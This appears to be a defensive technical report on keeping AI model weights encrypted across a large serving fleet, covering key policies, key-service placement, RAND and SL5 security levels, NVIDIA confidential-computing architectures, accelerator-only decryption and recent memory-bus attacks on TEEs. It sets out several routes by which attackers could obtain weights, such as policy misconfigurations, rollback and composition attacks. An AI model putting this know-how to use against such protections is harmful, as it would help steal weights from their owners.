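Someone who can write to the storage system could replace the encrypted weight file and its wrapped key with those of an older release. The older pair is genuine, so it decrypts without error.

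AWS's key service can prevent this with an *encryption context*, which is associated data for the wrapped key. When the company wraps the key, it supplies a label, such as the model's name and version, and unwrapping fails without the same label. As with the associated data for the chunks, the node must not take the expected label from storage that the attacker can change. The key policy can also require a particular label, so that the service stops unwrapping the keys of retired releases for anyone.

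A label does not protect against an attacker who has permission to wrap data, because they can make a valid wrapped key with whatever label the node expects. Only the machine that prepares a release needs this permission, and the company can withdraw it afterwards.

An AWS wrapped key contains a reference to the wrapping key that made it, but nothing protects that reference from alteration. A request to unwrap can name the wrapping key, but it does not have to. If it does not, an attacker can alter the reference so that the enclave uses a different wrapping key, possibly one with no restrictions.

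The defence is to build the full identifier of the correct wrapping key into the measured software, include it in every request and compare it with the identifier in the reply. Trail of Bits advises against short names for keys, because the same name can refer to a different key in another account or region, and the host can supply credentials that direct the enclave to that account or region.

On a serving node, these attacks mostly make the node load the wrong model rather than let the attacker steal weights, because the node only decrypts. The risk is greater on the machine that encrypts the weights before release. If an attacker gets that machine to use a wrapping key they control, it will encrypt the real weights under a data key that the attacker can unwrap. It needs the same defences as the nodes, although it is not part of the fleet.

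Software bugs can also make a sound protocol insecure. Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in AWS's C library for this exchange that an attacker on the host could use against the enclave. It recommends using other libraries.

### A policy that looks locked

Mistakes in the key policy are a more direct route to the weights. Trail of Bits gives an example policy in which one statement lets the enclave's role unwrap data keys if the enclave's measurement matches an approved value, and the other lets the account's "root" do anything with the key.

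In an AWS key policy, "root" means the whole account, not just a single, closely guarded user. The statement lets the account's administrators give any role access to the key through ordinary permissions. AWS allows a request if any one statement allows it, so a role with those permissions doesn't have to satisfy the condition about measurements. It can request the data key without an attestation and receive it in plain text, for example on an employee's laptop.

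This mistake is probably easy to make because AWS's default policy has the same gap. If a customer creates a wrapping key without writing a policy, AWS writes one that gives the account full access and lets its administrators grant permission to decrypt. AWS recommends narrowing this access and suggests a version of the policy that withholds decryption. Trail of Bits recommends naming one user or role, or adding a statement that denies access to everyone else. A denial is the stronger safeguard because it overrides any permission that someone adds later.

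Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about a similar gap with *debug mode*, which lets a developer look inside a running TEE. If the key service releases keys to a TEE in debug mode, the TEE is not isolated even though its attestation is genuine.

### Three places for the key service

Even a correct policy is only as safe as the system that stores and enforces it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places where a company could run its key service.

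| Place | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | It is convenient and may already support attestation | The provider, or an intruder in the company's cloud account, could get round the policy |
| A machine that the model's owner controls | An intruder in the cloud account cannot edit the policy | The owner must build the service, check attestations correctly and secure an outside connection |
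| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | Some TEEs have nowhere to keep a key through a restart |

In their example of the danger in the cloud provider's service, an attacker takes over an administrator's AWS account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in the company's storage, looks up which wrapping key protects them, and edits the key policy to gain access to that key. The attacker then asks the key service to unwrap the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights. The attacker doesn't have to attack a node or forge an attestation, so this would work even if all 2,000 nodes in the invented fleet were running in flawless TEEs.

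Running the key service on the owner's machine prevents an intruder who has only the cloud account from editing the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that it eliminates policy edits by an attacker, but that seems too strong, because an attacker can now target the account of whoever administers the owner's service. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design that gives key release to a separate authority, which by default does not administer the machines, and lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that the design does not protect against.

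The main benefit is that an attacker needs the encrypted file from one system and the key from another, and different people run the two. But the company's own service must then check the hardware's signature, and if it does so incorrectly, an attacker could run a malicious program and still pass attestation.

If the key service runs inside a TEE, the company can build the release rules into the measured software, so that nobody can change them without changing the measurement. Storing the key is difficult because some TEEs lose everything when they stop and have no repeatable source of secret random numbers from which to regenerate it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down, but acknowledge that this complicates the engineering. A company that did this would need several such TEEs in different places, or one power cut could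 destroy its only copy of the key.

For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when the weights need decrypting. This suits a model that starts rarely. In the invented fleet, a node needs the key every seven minutes on average, so the service would hardly ever be offline. The company could instead connect it briefly twice a day and start replacements in batches. Each replacement would wait six hours on average, leaving about 50 nodes, or 2.5% of the fleet, idle at any time. The company also could not add nodes between connections when demand jumped.

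### Changing the policy without giving away the key

Each update to the serving software changes its measurement, so a key policy that lists exact measurements needs an edit for every release. This rules out forbidding all edits, which would be the simplest way to stop an attacker from changing the policy. Somebody must be able to edit it, and an attacker who takes over that person's account can give themselves the weights.

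One way to avoid editing the policy for every software update is to approve a signer instead of a measurement. AWS can include the certificate used to sign an enclave's software in the attestation, and the policy can accept any software the company has signed. Fewer people then need permission to edit the policy.

The signing key, however, becomes as sensitive as the weights, because its holder can sign a program that obtains the data key and sends it out. Old versions also keep their valid signatures, so a policy that checks only the signer accepts them along with the current one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired version with a known security hole, use its genuine attestation to obtain the data key, and then exploit the hole.

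Trail of Bits describes how to make an AWS policy nearly permanent by denying everyone the right to change it. AWS makes the user override a safety check before it accepts such a policy. If the policy also requires an exact measurement of the software, a compromised administrator can't edit it to approve different software, but the company can't update the software under that policy either. To fix a bug, the company would have to create another wrapping key with a new policy and use it to wrap the data key again. It would not have to re-encrypt the terabyte of weights, but a trusted machine would need access to the data key, which would give attackers another target. The faulty software could keep using the old wrapping key until the company deleted that key.

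The policy is also not permanent. AWS Support can restore access to a wrapping key that nobody can manage any more, and Trail of Bits does not know how AWS verifies such requests. An attacker who deceived the support staff might be able to bypass the policy. An enclave can check the current policy against a hash built into its software before it requests a key, but someone could still change the policy after the check. Trail of Bits knows of no public log of policy changes that outsiders could verify.

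These gaps matter most to a company that wants to prove to its customers that even its own staff cannot get the key. A company that mainly wants to protect its weights from a hijacked account only needs to make changes slow and visible. At level 3, RAND asks that at least two people approve each update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass them. At level 4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that people and programs use to access the weights, so that others can see a malicious change and block it.

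Changes to key policies should probably be handled the same way, though the delay could apply only to changes that widen access. Removing a faulty version from the approved list doesn't release the weights to anyone new, so it can take effect immediately. An attacker could abuse such removals to stop new nodes from starting, but this would cause an outage rather than a theft of the weights. The approval system must also be the only way to change the policy. If an administrator can still edit the policy directly in the cloud console, so can an attacker who takes over the administrator's account.

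### RAND's level 4 rule

RAND's level 4 calls for TEEs that are protected against physical attack and run only approved, audited and signed code. The weights must be encrypted with "a key generated within the TEE and stored only within the TEE".

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively requires a key service inside the TEE. Their reading is well informed but not independent. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, says its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored the RAND study.

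The usual cloud arrangement breaks the rule even with attestation on every node, because the data key originates in the key service or on the machine that prepares the release. The key service also handles the key again each time it unwraps it. This leaves open whether a fleet can comply and still keep its single encrypted file.

**Passing the key between TEEs.** A program in one TEE generates the data key and encrypts the weights. When a new node starts, it sends its attestation to a TEE that already has the key. That TEE checks the measurements and encrypts the data key to the new node's public key, just as a key service would. Every node can use the same encrypted file, and the key is never unencrypted outside a TEE.

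Whether a shared file complies depends on what "the TEE" means. A more sensible reading than "one machine" is that the key may exist only inside TEEs that run the audited code, which a shared file can satisfy. If "the TEE" meant one machine, the rule would exclude every fleet, because two machines that exchange weights over an encrypted connection must share at least a temporary key. That is very unlikely to be the intention, since RAND allows several "protected setups", each with its own copy of the weights, and a setup can be anything from one device to a whole data centre.

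The older TEEs still have to accept the next version of the software, or the fleet could never update. In practice they would use a list of measurements that the company signs, which brings back the problem of who controls the signing key.

Alternatively, a TEE that already has the weights decrypts them and sends them to the new node over an attested, encrypted connection. The new node then encrypts its local copy with a key it generates itself, so no long-lived key exists in more than one TEE.

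The traffic is manageable on an ordinary day. Each of the invented fleet's four regions replaces 50 nodes a day, and sending 1 TB to a node at 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds, so one sender per region would be busy for 67 minutes a day. If a region of 500 nodes had to restart from one surviving copy, a single sender would need 11 hours. If each node passed the weights on after receiving them, the number of copies would double every 80 seconds and the region could recover in about 12 minutes, as long as the network could carry the traffic.

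| | One shared data key | One key per node |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that have held the same key after 30 days | 8,000 | 1 |
| What a stolen key decrypts | Every encrypted copy in the fleet | One node's local copy |
| Source of a new node's weights | Ordinary storage | Another TEE |
| If every TEE loses power | The encrypted file is useless unless a TEE has preserved the key | Each local copy is useless unless its TEE has preserved the key |

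Another level 4 measure is a reason to use separate keys. RAND wants hardware to limit how much data can leave a protected setup, and suggests a yearly total of about 5% of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB file, that is 50 GB a year, so stealing the whole file over the network would take 20 years at that rate. But a data key is only 32 bytes. If the company keeps encrypted copies in storage outside the setup, an attacker can take the file from there and then needs to get only the key out of the setup, and no practical limit on traffic would prevent that.

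Because of the same limit, TEEs cannot send whole copies of the weights between data centres whenever a node fails. Each data centre therefore needs its own source, which the company would set up through the approval process for deliberate copies. The company must also leave no readable copy from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend either destroying that copy straight after encryption or keeping the weights inside a TEE from training onwards.

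On a reasonable reading of the rule, a fleet can therefore meet the key-handling part of level 4 with one shared file. Separate keys fit the rule's purpose better and are practical at ordinary replacement rates, but they require the company to build a distribution system instead of using simple downloads.

Neither arrangement fully meets level 4 on the usual commercial hardware, because that level also requires the TEEs to resist physical attack. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not meet this requirement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft that develops RAND's highest level, finds that commercial designs still exclude physical attacks from the threats they address.

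The draft calls for accelerators that keep keys in a separate secure component, which the rest of the machine cannot read. Each group of machines with access to the weights must be in a single building, with no direct network connection to other such groups. Large transfers between groups must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues wrote these rules mainly for companies that use their most advanced models for internal research, on a network with no outside connections. A fleet that answers the public over the internet could adopt the key storage but not the isolation.

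## Where the weights are decrypted in published designs

After a key service releases a data key, some component uses it to decrypt the weight file, and every component that handles the weights from then on can read them. In published designs, decryption happens anywhere from the storage service, before the file leaves storage, to the accelerator that computes with the weights. In general, the later the weights are decrypted, the fewer people and programs can read them.

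The evidence comes from product documentation, draft standards and reference architectures (blueprints that a supplier has tested and recommends). These documents show what suppliers offer and what standards writers want, but not what any particular company runs.

| Where decryption happens | Who can read the weights | Who can read the data key | Theft that encryption now also stops |
|---|---|---|---|
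| Storage service | The storage service, anyone allowed to read the file, and the node's administrators | The storage service | Removing disks from the storage system |
| Loading program on the node | The node's operating system and administrators, and any program that can read the loader's output | The loader and the node's administrators | Downloading the file with stolen storage credentials |
| Serving program | That program, the operating system and the administrators | The same | Copying a readable file from the node's disk |
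| Confidential virtual machine | Software inside the virtual machine, and its GPUs | Software inside the virtual machine, and whoever runs key release | Reading the node's memory as its administrator |
| Accelerator | The accelerator and its firmware | The accelerator, and whoever runs key release | Breaking into the main processor's TEE |

### Decryption in the storage service

With *server-side encryption*, a cloud storage service encrypts each file when it arrives and stores a wrapped data key with it. When an authorised program asks for the file, the service unwraps the data key, decrypts the file and sends the readable contents over an encrypted connection. Amazon S3 has encrypted every new file on the server side by default since January 2023. A company can therefore truthfully say that its stored weights are encrypted even if it has never decided who may decrypt them.

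Server-side encryption protects the weights if a thief takes a disk from the data centre or buys one that the provider failed to wipe. But the service decrypts the file for any reader with permission, whether that is a serving node, an engineer's laptop or an intruder with stolen credentials. The company can choose a wrapping key with its own key policy, so that a reader also needs permission to use the key. Serving nodes need both permissions, however, so an intruder who steals the credentials of their role gets both.

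The arrangement's one real advantage is that the node never receives the data key. In the invented fleet, none of the 8,000 past and present nodes would have held it. An intruder on a node would have to copy out the terabyte of weights instead of a 32-byte key, and a transfer that large is much easier to notice. Designs that decrypt on the node lose this advantage but hide the weights from the storage system and everyone who can read from it.

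### Decryption on an ordinary node

With *client-side encryption*, as in the seven-step scheme, the file stays encrypted until it reaches the node, so someone who steals the storage credentials still needs a separate key release to read the weights.

The node can run a loading program that fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the data key, decrypts them and leaves them where the serving program can read them. The serving program handles requests from the public, so attackers are most likely to get in through it. Because it doesn't need access to the data key, a flaw in it could expose the weights but not the key. This protection requires the two programs to have separate identities, which takes extra work because a cloud role usually belongs to the whole machine.

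If the loader writes its output to disk, it creates the readable copy that developers should avoid under the European code. Encrypting the node's disk protects that copy if someone removes the drive, but it has the same weakness as server-side encryption, because the operating system of a running machine decrypts the file for any program with permission to read it.

The serving program can avoid the need for a readable file by decrypting the weights itself and keeping them in memory, as CryptoTensors does. An administrator can still copy that memory with a debugger, and the operating system may write parts of it to disk when memory runs short or the program crashes.

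Moving decryption into the serving program also puts the data key in the memory of a program that strangers can reach. A bug that leaked a few dozen bytes of that memory could reveal the key. The program can erase the key once it has loaded all the weights, but if it decrypts tensors on first use, it has to keep the key until every tensor has been decrypted. A separate loader is safer in this respect, although it decrypts the weights earlier.

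In both arrangements, the node's administrators can read everything, and so can anyone who controls the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines on a host.

### NVIDIA's design for virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine is meant to exclude those people. In 2026 NVIDIA published two reference architectures for serving models this way, one for plain virtual machines and one for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the Kubernetes version says it is intended for sellers of leading or proprietary models who want to run them on a customer's premises, where the model's owner and the machine's operator are different companies. The same separation could suit a company that runs its own fleet but does not want its infrastructure staff to have the weights.

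The virtual machine version works as follows, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*:

1. The model provider builds and signs the *guest image*, which contains all the software that will run inside the virtual machine. It encrypts the weights, writes the rules for key release and gives the keys and rules to a key service.
2. The platform operator sets up the host's firmware and operating system, assigns the GPUs and turns on their confidential mode.
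3. The operator starts the virtual machine from the provider's image.
4. A verifier sends the virtual machine a new random number. A program inside collects evidence about the processor, the GPUs and the guest software, all tied to that number.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values.
6. A key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result.
7. The broker sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
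8. The serving software reads the weights inside protected memory.
9. The service starts to accept requests.

The random number in the fourth step makes each piece of evidence valid for only one exchange, which prevents the reuse that Trail of Bits found possible with AWS's key service.

The GPU evidence matters as much as the processor evidence, because without it an approved virtual machine could pass the weights to a GPU whose protections were off. Red Hat explains that when those protections are on, hardware firewalls set aside a region of the GPU's memory that the host cannot read. The main processor still handles the whole model in plaintext before re-encrypting the weights for the GPU, so the scheme depends on both chips.

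NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the guest image to what serving needs and turns off remote login, even for the provider's staff. The encrypted weights can come inside the image, on attached storage or by download after start-up. The software may write decrypted weights only to encrypted storage belonging to the virtual machine, and only if the provider's policy allows it. Temporary decrypted files must stay inside the virtual machine, which removes them at shutdown.

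NVIDIA tested the design with products from Fortanix, a security company whose software checks the attestations and holds the keys. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes the test machine as a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs have about 760 GiB (816 GB) of memory in total. The invented fleet's 1 TB model would not fit, so a company using these machines would have to split the model across at least two servers and protect the traffic between them.

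The same document lists what was missing for production use. Ubuntu 24.04's standard packages lacked some of the host software that AMD's and Intel's TEEs need, so operators had to install special builds or use a newer version. The model provider is also responsible for securing the guest image. This is ordinary engineering work, but it takes more than changing a setting on a company's existing machines.

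### Kubernetes and the key broker

Kubernetes is harder to fit into this scheme because it controls the programs it runs. It assigns each program to a machine, passes in its settings, attaches its storage and restarts it after a failure. Administrators can normally use it to open a command line inside a running program. If the weights are to stay secret from those administrators, Kubernetes has to do most of its job without access to the program's contents.

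Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs each *pod* (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) in its own small confidential virtual machine, which Kata Containers creates. An agent inside the virtual machine allows only a fixed list of commands, so an administrator cannot open a command line there. The virtual machine also downloads and unpacks the program's files itself, because the host could otherwise read or alter them (NVIDIA describes both measures).

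The data key comes from a system called Trustee, whose *key broker service* receives requests and releases secrets. According to Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation*, the broker relies on an attestation service to check evidence, a reference value service to keep the list of approved measurements, and usually a separate key service to store the keys. Inside the virtual machine, a program called the *attestation agent* gathers evidence for Trustee, and another, the *confidential data hub*, receives the secrets.

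The Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists twelve steps, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives more detail on those that involve the broker. Put together, they run like this:

1. The model provider signs the program, encrypts the weights and defines the release policy. The software supplier and the platform operator register the approved measurements.
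2. Kubernetes chooses a suitable node, and Kata starts the pod in a measured virtual machine.
3. The confidential data hub asks the key broker for the model's key.
4. The attestation agent gets a new random number and collects evidence about the processor, GPU, guest software, serving program, runtime policy and identity.
5. The broker forwards the evidence to the attestation service, which compares it with the approved measurements. It can pass the hardware reports to services run by NVIDIA or Intel.
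6. If everything matches, the broker returns a token. The agent uses the token to ask for the key.
7. The broker fetches the key from its key service and sends it to the confidential data hub.
8. The hub gives the key to the serving program, which decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The serving program therefore receives the data key. A flaw in that program can expose the key as well as the weights, just as it can on an ordinary node.

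Attestation protects the weights only if the broker is configured to enforce it. According to NVIDIA, Trustee by default refuses requests without valid evidence from a TEE. Red Hat packages the same software with two profiles, and Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes the restricted one as intended for production. The permissive profile is useful for trying out the system, but it allows every request, so a company that left it in place would get no protection from attestation.

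The fleet also cannot start without Trustee. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the general release does not cover running several brokers for reliability or connecting an external key service, so operators have to arrange both. In the invented fleet, an hour without the broker would have little effect, keeping about eight replacement nodes out of service. But if a region of 500 nodes lost power during that hour, none of them could load the model until the broker came back.

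NVIDIA made the first general release of the Kubernetes architecture in May 2026. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* for Kubernetes calls it ready for production in regulated industries, although Red Hat still offered the GPU features in its version only as a preview. Every GPU in a machine has to be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that uses more than one GPU has to take all the GPUs in the machine. Neither rule is much of a limitation for a large model that needs the whole machine anyway.

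### What the two architectures exclude

NVIDIA states plainly what the virtual machine design does not protect against, and the Kubernetes version has nearly the same list:

- physical attacks on the hardware;
- *side channels*, which let an attacker infer secrets from effects such as timing or patterns of memory use;
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release;
- vulnerable serving software inside the virtual machine;
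- a malicious program from the model provider;
- a program that writes users' data into its own logs;
- an operator who turns the machine off or blocks its network.

The last three mostly concern the customer or the availability of the service. The first four could each cost a company its weights.

For a fleet that serves the public, vulnerable serving software is probably the most pressing risk. It processes input from strangers, changes often, and has to run inside the virtual machine that holds the weights. Memory encryption does not stop an attacker who controls a program that is allowed to read the memory. The model is then exposed, although the architecture still makes it hard for the attacker to reach the rest of the host or neighbouring virtual machines.

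Two-person approval of policy changes would deal with a single bad key-release administrator, but the company has to add it.

The risk of physical attack depends on who controls the building. A company that serves a model from its own data centre can guard the machines with locks and cameras, but a model seller who ships encrypted weights to a customer's site cannot. The architecture is supposed to protect the weights from that customer, among others. NVIDIA advises operators to keep the hosts in physically secure data centres, which at a customer's site amounts to trusting the customer not to open the machines.

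### Confidential bare metal, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA now offers a third arrangement, which its *Confidential AI Solutions* calls Confidential Bare-Metal. Of the three, it comes closest to the situation of a company with a large serving fleet on rented machines. The model's owner operates and verifies whole servers itself, with no other company's hypervisor underneath. The Chinese news site Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) dates the launch to 21 October 2026 and describes the intended users as frontier developers working on other companies' infrastructure.

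This arrangement puts the infrastructure provider outside the boundary, but the developer's operators run the machines from inside it. It therefore protects the weights better against theft by the cloud provider's staff than against theft by the developer's own staff. A developer who wants protection from both would need to restrict its administrators by other means, such as software images without remote login.

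The newer chips mainly extend the protection to more hardware. Large models run on several GPUs at once, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. With the older H100 and H200, operators must use a special mode to give several GPUs to one confidential virtual machine. Blackwell's B200 supports this in its normal confidential mode, and Blackwell also introduced encryption of NVLink traffic.

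Rubin, the next generation, extends this protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A company could spread a model of several terabytes across the rack and still keep it in one protected area. With eight-GPU servers, it would have to protect the connections between machines separately.

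Both generations still require trusting the CPU. NVIDIA describes Rubin's CPUs and GPUs as part of the same "unified security domain." An attacker who broke the CPU's TEE could still reach the weights on their way to the GPU.

### Google, Amazon and AMD accelerators

Support for confidential computing is less clear on chips not made by NVIDIA. elsiejang1 wrote in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs had no confidential computing as of an October 2025 workshop. A month later, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on TPUs inside what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. Google presented the service as protection for users' data. The announcement shows that Google has built some kind of isolation around TPUs, but it does not establish that the chip itself can prevent the host from accessing the weights.

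Amazon said in April 2024 that it planned to use its Nitro system and key service to offer an encrypted path for models and data to its Trainium2 accelerators and to Blackwell GPUs. That path would be close to what NVIDIA's architectures provide, but a plan from 2024 is weak evidence about Trainium nodes in service today.

The frequent references to AMD in NVIDIA's documents are to SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's CPUs that protects virtual machines, not to AMD's accelerators. A confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU does not automatically protect data on an AMD accelerator. A buyer needs separate evidence that the accelerator can attest to its own state and block the host from its memory.

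When an accelerator lacks these features, a company can still try to protect the weights using components outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish accelerators with native support from bridged designs, which connect an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the main processor. In a bridged design, trusted software has to keep everything else on the host away from the accelerator's memory, because the accelerator lacks that protection. A single error in that software, or in the settings that control which devices can reach which memory, could expose the whole model.

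### The SL5 draft: decryption only in the accelerator

The SL5 draft standard goes furthest among the published requirements. Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to stay encrypted from their origin until they are inside the accelerator, so that the host machine would carry them but could never read them. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that aims to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft's acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

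This requires the accelerator to follow a strict order. It must cut off the host's access to the part of accelerator memory that will hold the decrypted data before it decrypts anything, and it must finish encrypting whatever is there before it restores access. If it did either step out of order, a hostile host could copy readable weights during the gap, however short.

The keys would stay in the accelerator's separate key store, called a *secure element*. The manufacturer would build a permanent identity key into each chip so the chip can prove its identity to a remote key service. In an envelope scheme, the key service would then encrypt the data key for the accelerator, and no program on the node would hold it in readable form.

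That would mean more key releases, though still few. If every node in the invented fleet has eight accelerators, 200 new nodes a day would need 1,600 releases instead of 200, or about 51 kilobytes in total. The company could also encrypt each accelerator's share of the weights under its own data key. Breaking into one chip would then expose only the key to an eighth of the model. The node's software could not combine the eight keys because it would never see them.

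Even if the host cannot access the accelerator's memory, it still controls what the accelerator does. Thiergart and colleagues describe *composition attacks*, in which an attacker arranges permitted operations in an order that leaks data. For example, an accelerator has to be able to copy results out, and a host that could aim the same copy operation at the weights would need no forbidden command. The draft therefore requires the accelerator to run only signed code and calls for a further safeguard against harmful combinations. It suggests checking the whole sequence of operations, or merging operations into larger blocks verified as safe.

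Blackwell falls short of this because its memory isolation and code checking depend on a TEE in the main processor, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control both. Thiergart and colleagues also find that current commercial products have no defence against composition attacks. They advise companies to approach chip makers while new chips are still being designed, because such features take years to develop and can't be added afterwards.

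Under the draft, companies would test a sample of the chips that arrive to confirm that memory isolation works, attestations are valid and the chips reject unsigned firmware. The last test is especially important because firmware carries out all the other protections, so an attacker who could replace it could turn them off.

These requirements come from a version 0.1 document, so they are evidence of what some well-informed security specialists think a company would need to do against the strongest attackers. The draft cites a research prototype to show that an accelerator can work this way.

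### Ascend-CC and GuardAIn

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), from Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, proposes a design that trusts only the accelerator, built for Huawei's Ascend chips. Their later version of the work, *GUARDAIN*, adds results for training and explains the mechanism in detail.

One paper assumes that the cloud provider controls everything outside the accelerator, including the host's operating system, drivers and AI software. It argues that confidential virtual machines make the user trust too much: a second chip, a whole guest operating system and the accelerator's driver. A flaw in any of these can expose the model, and researchers have repeatedly found side channels in the TEEs of main processors.

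In GuardAIn, the accelerator boots firmware signed by the manufacturer and proves its state to the model's owner. The two sides derive a key, and the owner sends the model encrypted. The host places the encrypted model in the accelerator's memory, which the host can normally read and write. Before decrypting and running the model, the accelerator removes the host's access by deleting the entries that map this memory into the host's address space. It encrypts the results before the host regains access. The SL5 draft requires the same order of steps.

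GuardAIn also defends against composition attacks. An accelerator works through a list of tasks that the host prepares. To multiply two matrices, the list might tell it to copy the matrices in, multiply them, and copy the result out. If one matrix holds secret weights, a malicious host could add a task that copies that matrix out as well. GuardAIn checks the list against the model's own list before it runs anything, so an added task causes the check to fail.

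The team changed the firmware of an Ascend 910A and ran language models of up to 13 billion parameters. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the protection slowed a 125-million-parameter model by 0.91% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.028%. The slowdown is larger for small models because a fixed amount of extra work takes up a larger share of a short computation. Training a 162-million-parameter language model was 0.16% slower. AI frameworks such as PyTorch needed no changes.

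These results are good evidence that excluding the host need not be slow, at least on one chip, but they are weaker evidence about a serving fleet. A 910A has 32 GB of memory, so the invented fleet's model would need at least 32 of them, and traffic between chips would also need protection. GuardAIn serves one customer per chip at a time, which would not be a problem for a company that fills its accelerators with a single model. Its threat model excludes side channels, as NVIDIA's does. The user still has to trust the manufacturer, whose signing key could be used to approve firmware that leaks the weights.

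Dhar and colleagues argue that the approach would carry over to GPUs and TPUs, which also work through lists of tasks. Others have reached similar designs. In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed an accelerator TEE that works with any main processor and aims to resist hardware attacks too, though they evaluated it in a simulator. *SECURING MACHINE LEARNING MODELS DURING EDGE INFERENCE* (2026), a short technical disclosure, describes an accelerator that locks its memory, decrypts weights with secrets stored inside it, and lets a remote user exchange keys directly with the chip. Both designs are still far from being products that a company could buy.

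### RAND's secure inference data centres

A company that cannot wait for new chips could instead isolate its data center. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built sites to protect finished models against the most advanced state attackers. The design strictly separates the system's parts and connects them with *data diodes*, devices that physically restrict data to one direction. Mathematical proofs would cover the rules for communication between parts, and each component would have only the features it needs.

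RAND says companies could build such sites now with proven technology, and recommends that they start detailed design and prototypes. By contrast, the SL5 draft's rules for accelerators depend on what chip makers do over the next few years. A physically secure building also addresses the physical attacks that NVIDIA's architectures leave out of scope.

RAND's design is less flexible because it limits connections, fixes the software and restricts physical access. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A public service such as the invented fleet updates its software often and sends technicians to replace failed hardware every day. Its operator could use parts of the design for a smaller number of especially sensitive models, but could not easily apply all of the design's rules to 2,000 nodes in four regions.

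### What companies have disclosed about their own fleets

Two years before the SL5 draft, OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU and decrypting them there (*Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, May 2024). Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, so a company could encrypt a model that only particular chips could decrypt. OpenAI said the industry still had to develop this technology. The proposal is not evidence that OpenAI's nodes worked this way then or do now.

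A month later, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, OpenAI described some of the measures it was actually using for research models. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held the weights, the storage had private network connections, and OpenAI controlled outgoing traffic. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of stronger protections described two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Limits on outgoing data are most useful once weights are readable, so they work alongside encryption, but they don't indicate where decryption takes place.

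According to NVIDIA, Apple will use NVIDIA's confidential computing to expand Private Cloud Compute, which runs Apple's larger AI models on servers, and Dell and SpaceXAI use it with Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights at customers' sites. These are real deployments or commitments, but confidential computing is easiest to justify in such cases, because Apple wants to prove something to its users and SpaceXAI is putting its weights on customers' premises. A developer serving its own model from its own machines has less need to prove anything to outsiders.

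Outsiders cannot tell from these statements where OpenAI, Anthropic or Google decrypts the weights of its main public models, how many nodes share a data key, or whether the key service requires attestation. Cloud providers' documentation does not answer these questions either, because it describes features customers can enable, and a provider may run its own models differently.

Some copies of the weights may be outside the serving fleet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI on data centres and model weights, a leader of the SL5 effort says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become rarer. If one of those copies is readable, a thief does not need to attack the nodes or the key service.

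## What attack experiments show about decryption on nodes

A confidential virtual machine protects the data key and the weights only as long as its memory encryption and attestations remain secure. Since September 2025, researchers have broken one or both on several generations of server processors. These controlled experiments show that the protection can fail under stated conditions, but they are not evidence that anyone has stolen model weights this way.

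### Attacks on the memory bus

An *interposer* is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, where it can observe or change the traffic to and from the processor. Lee, Jung and colleagues had already used one to observe TEEs' memory traffic in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), but such a set-up then reportedly cost about $170,000, while the newer ones cost less than $1,000.

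Cheap equipment is enough for these attacks because memory encryption in server TEEs is deterministic. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, so an observer can recognise repeated values. A fresh nonce for each write would prevent this, as it does in AES-GCM. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up its earlier, stronger method when it raised the amount of memory a TEE could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB.

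The four attacks that matter most for serving nodes target AMD's SEV-SNP and two Intel TEEs, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

| Attack | Hardware | Cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
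| TEE.fail, October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation key from a fully updated machine, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
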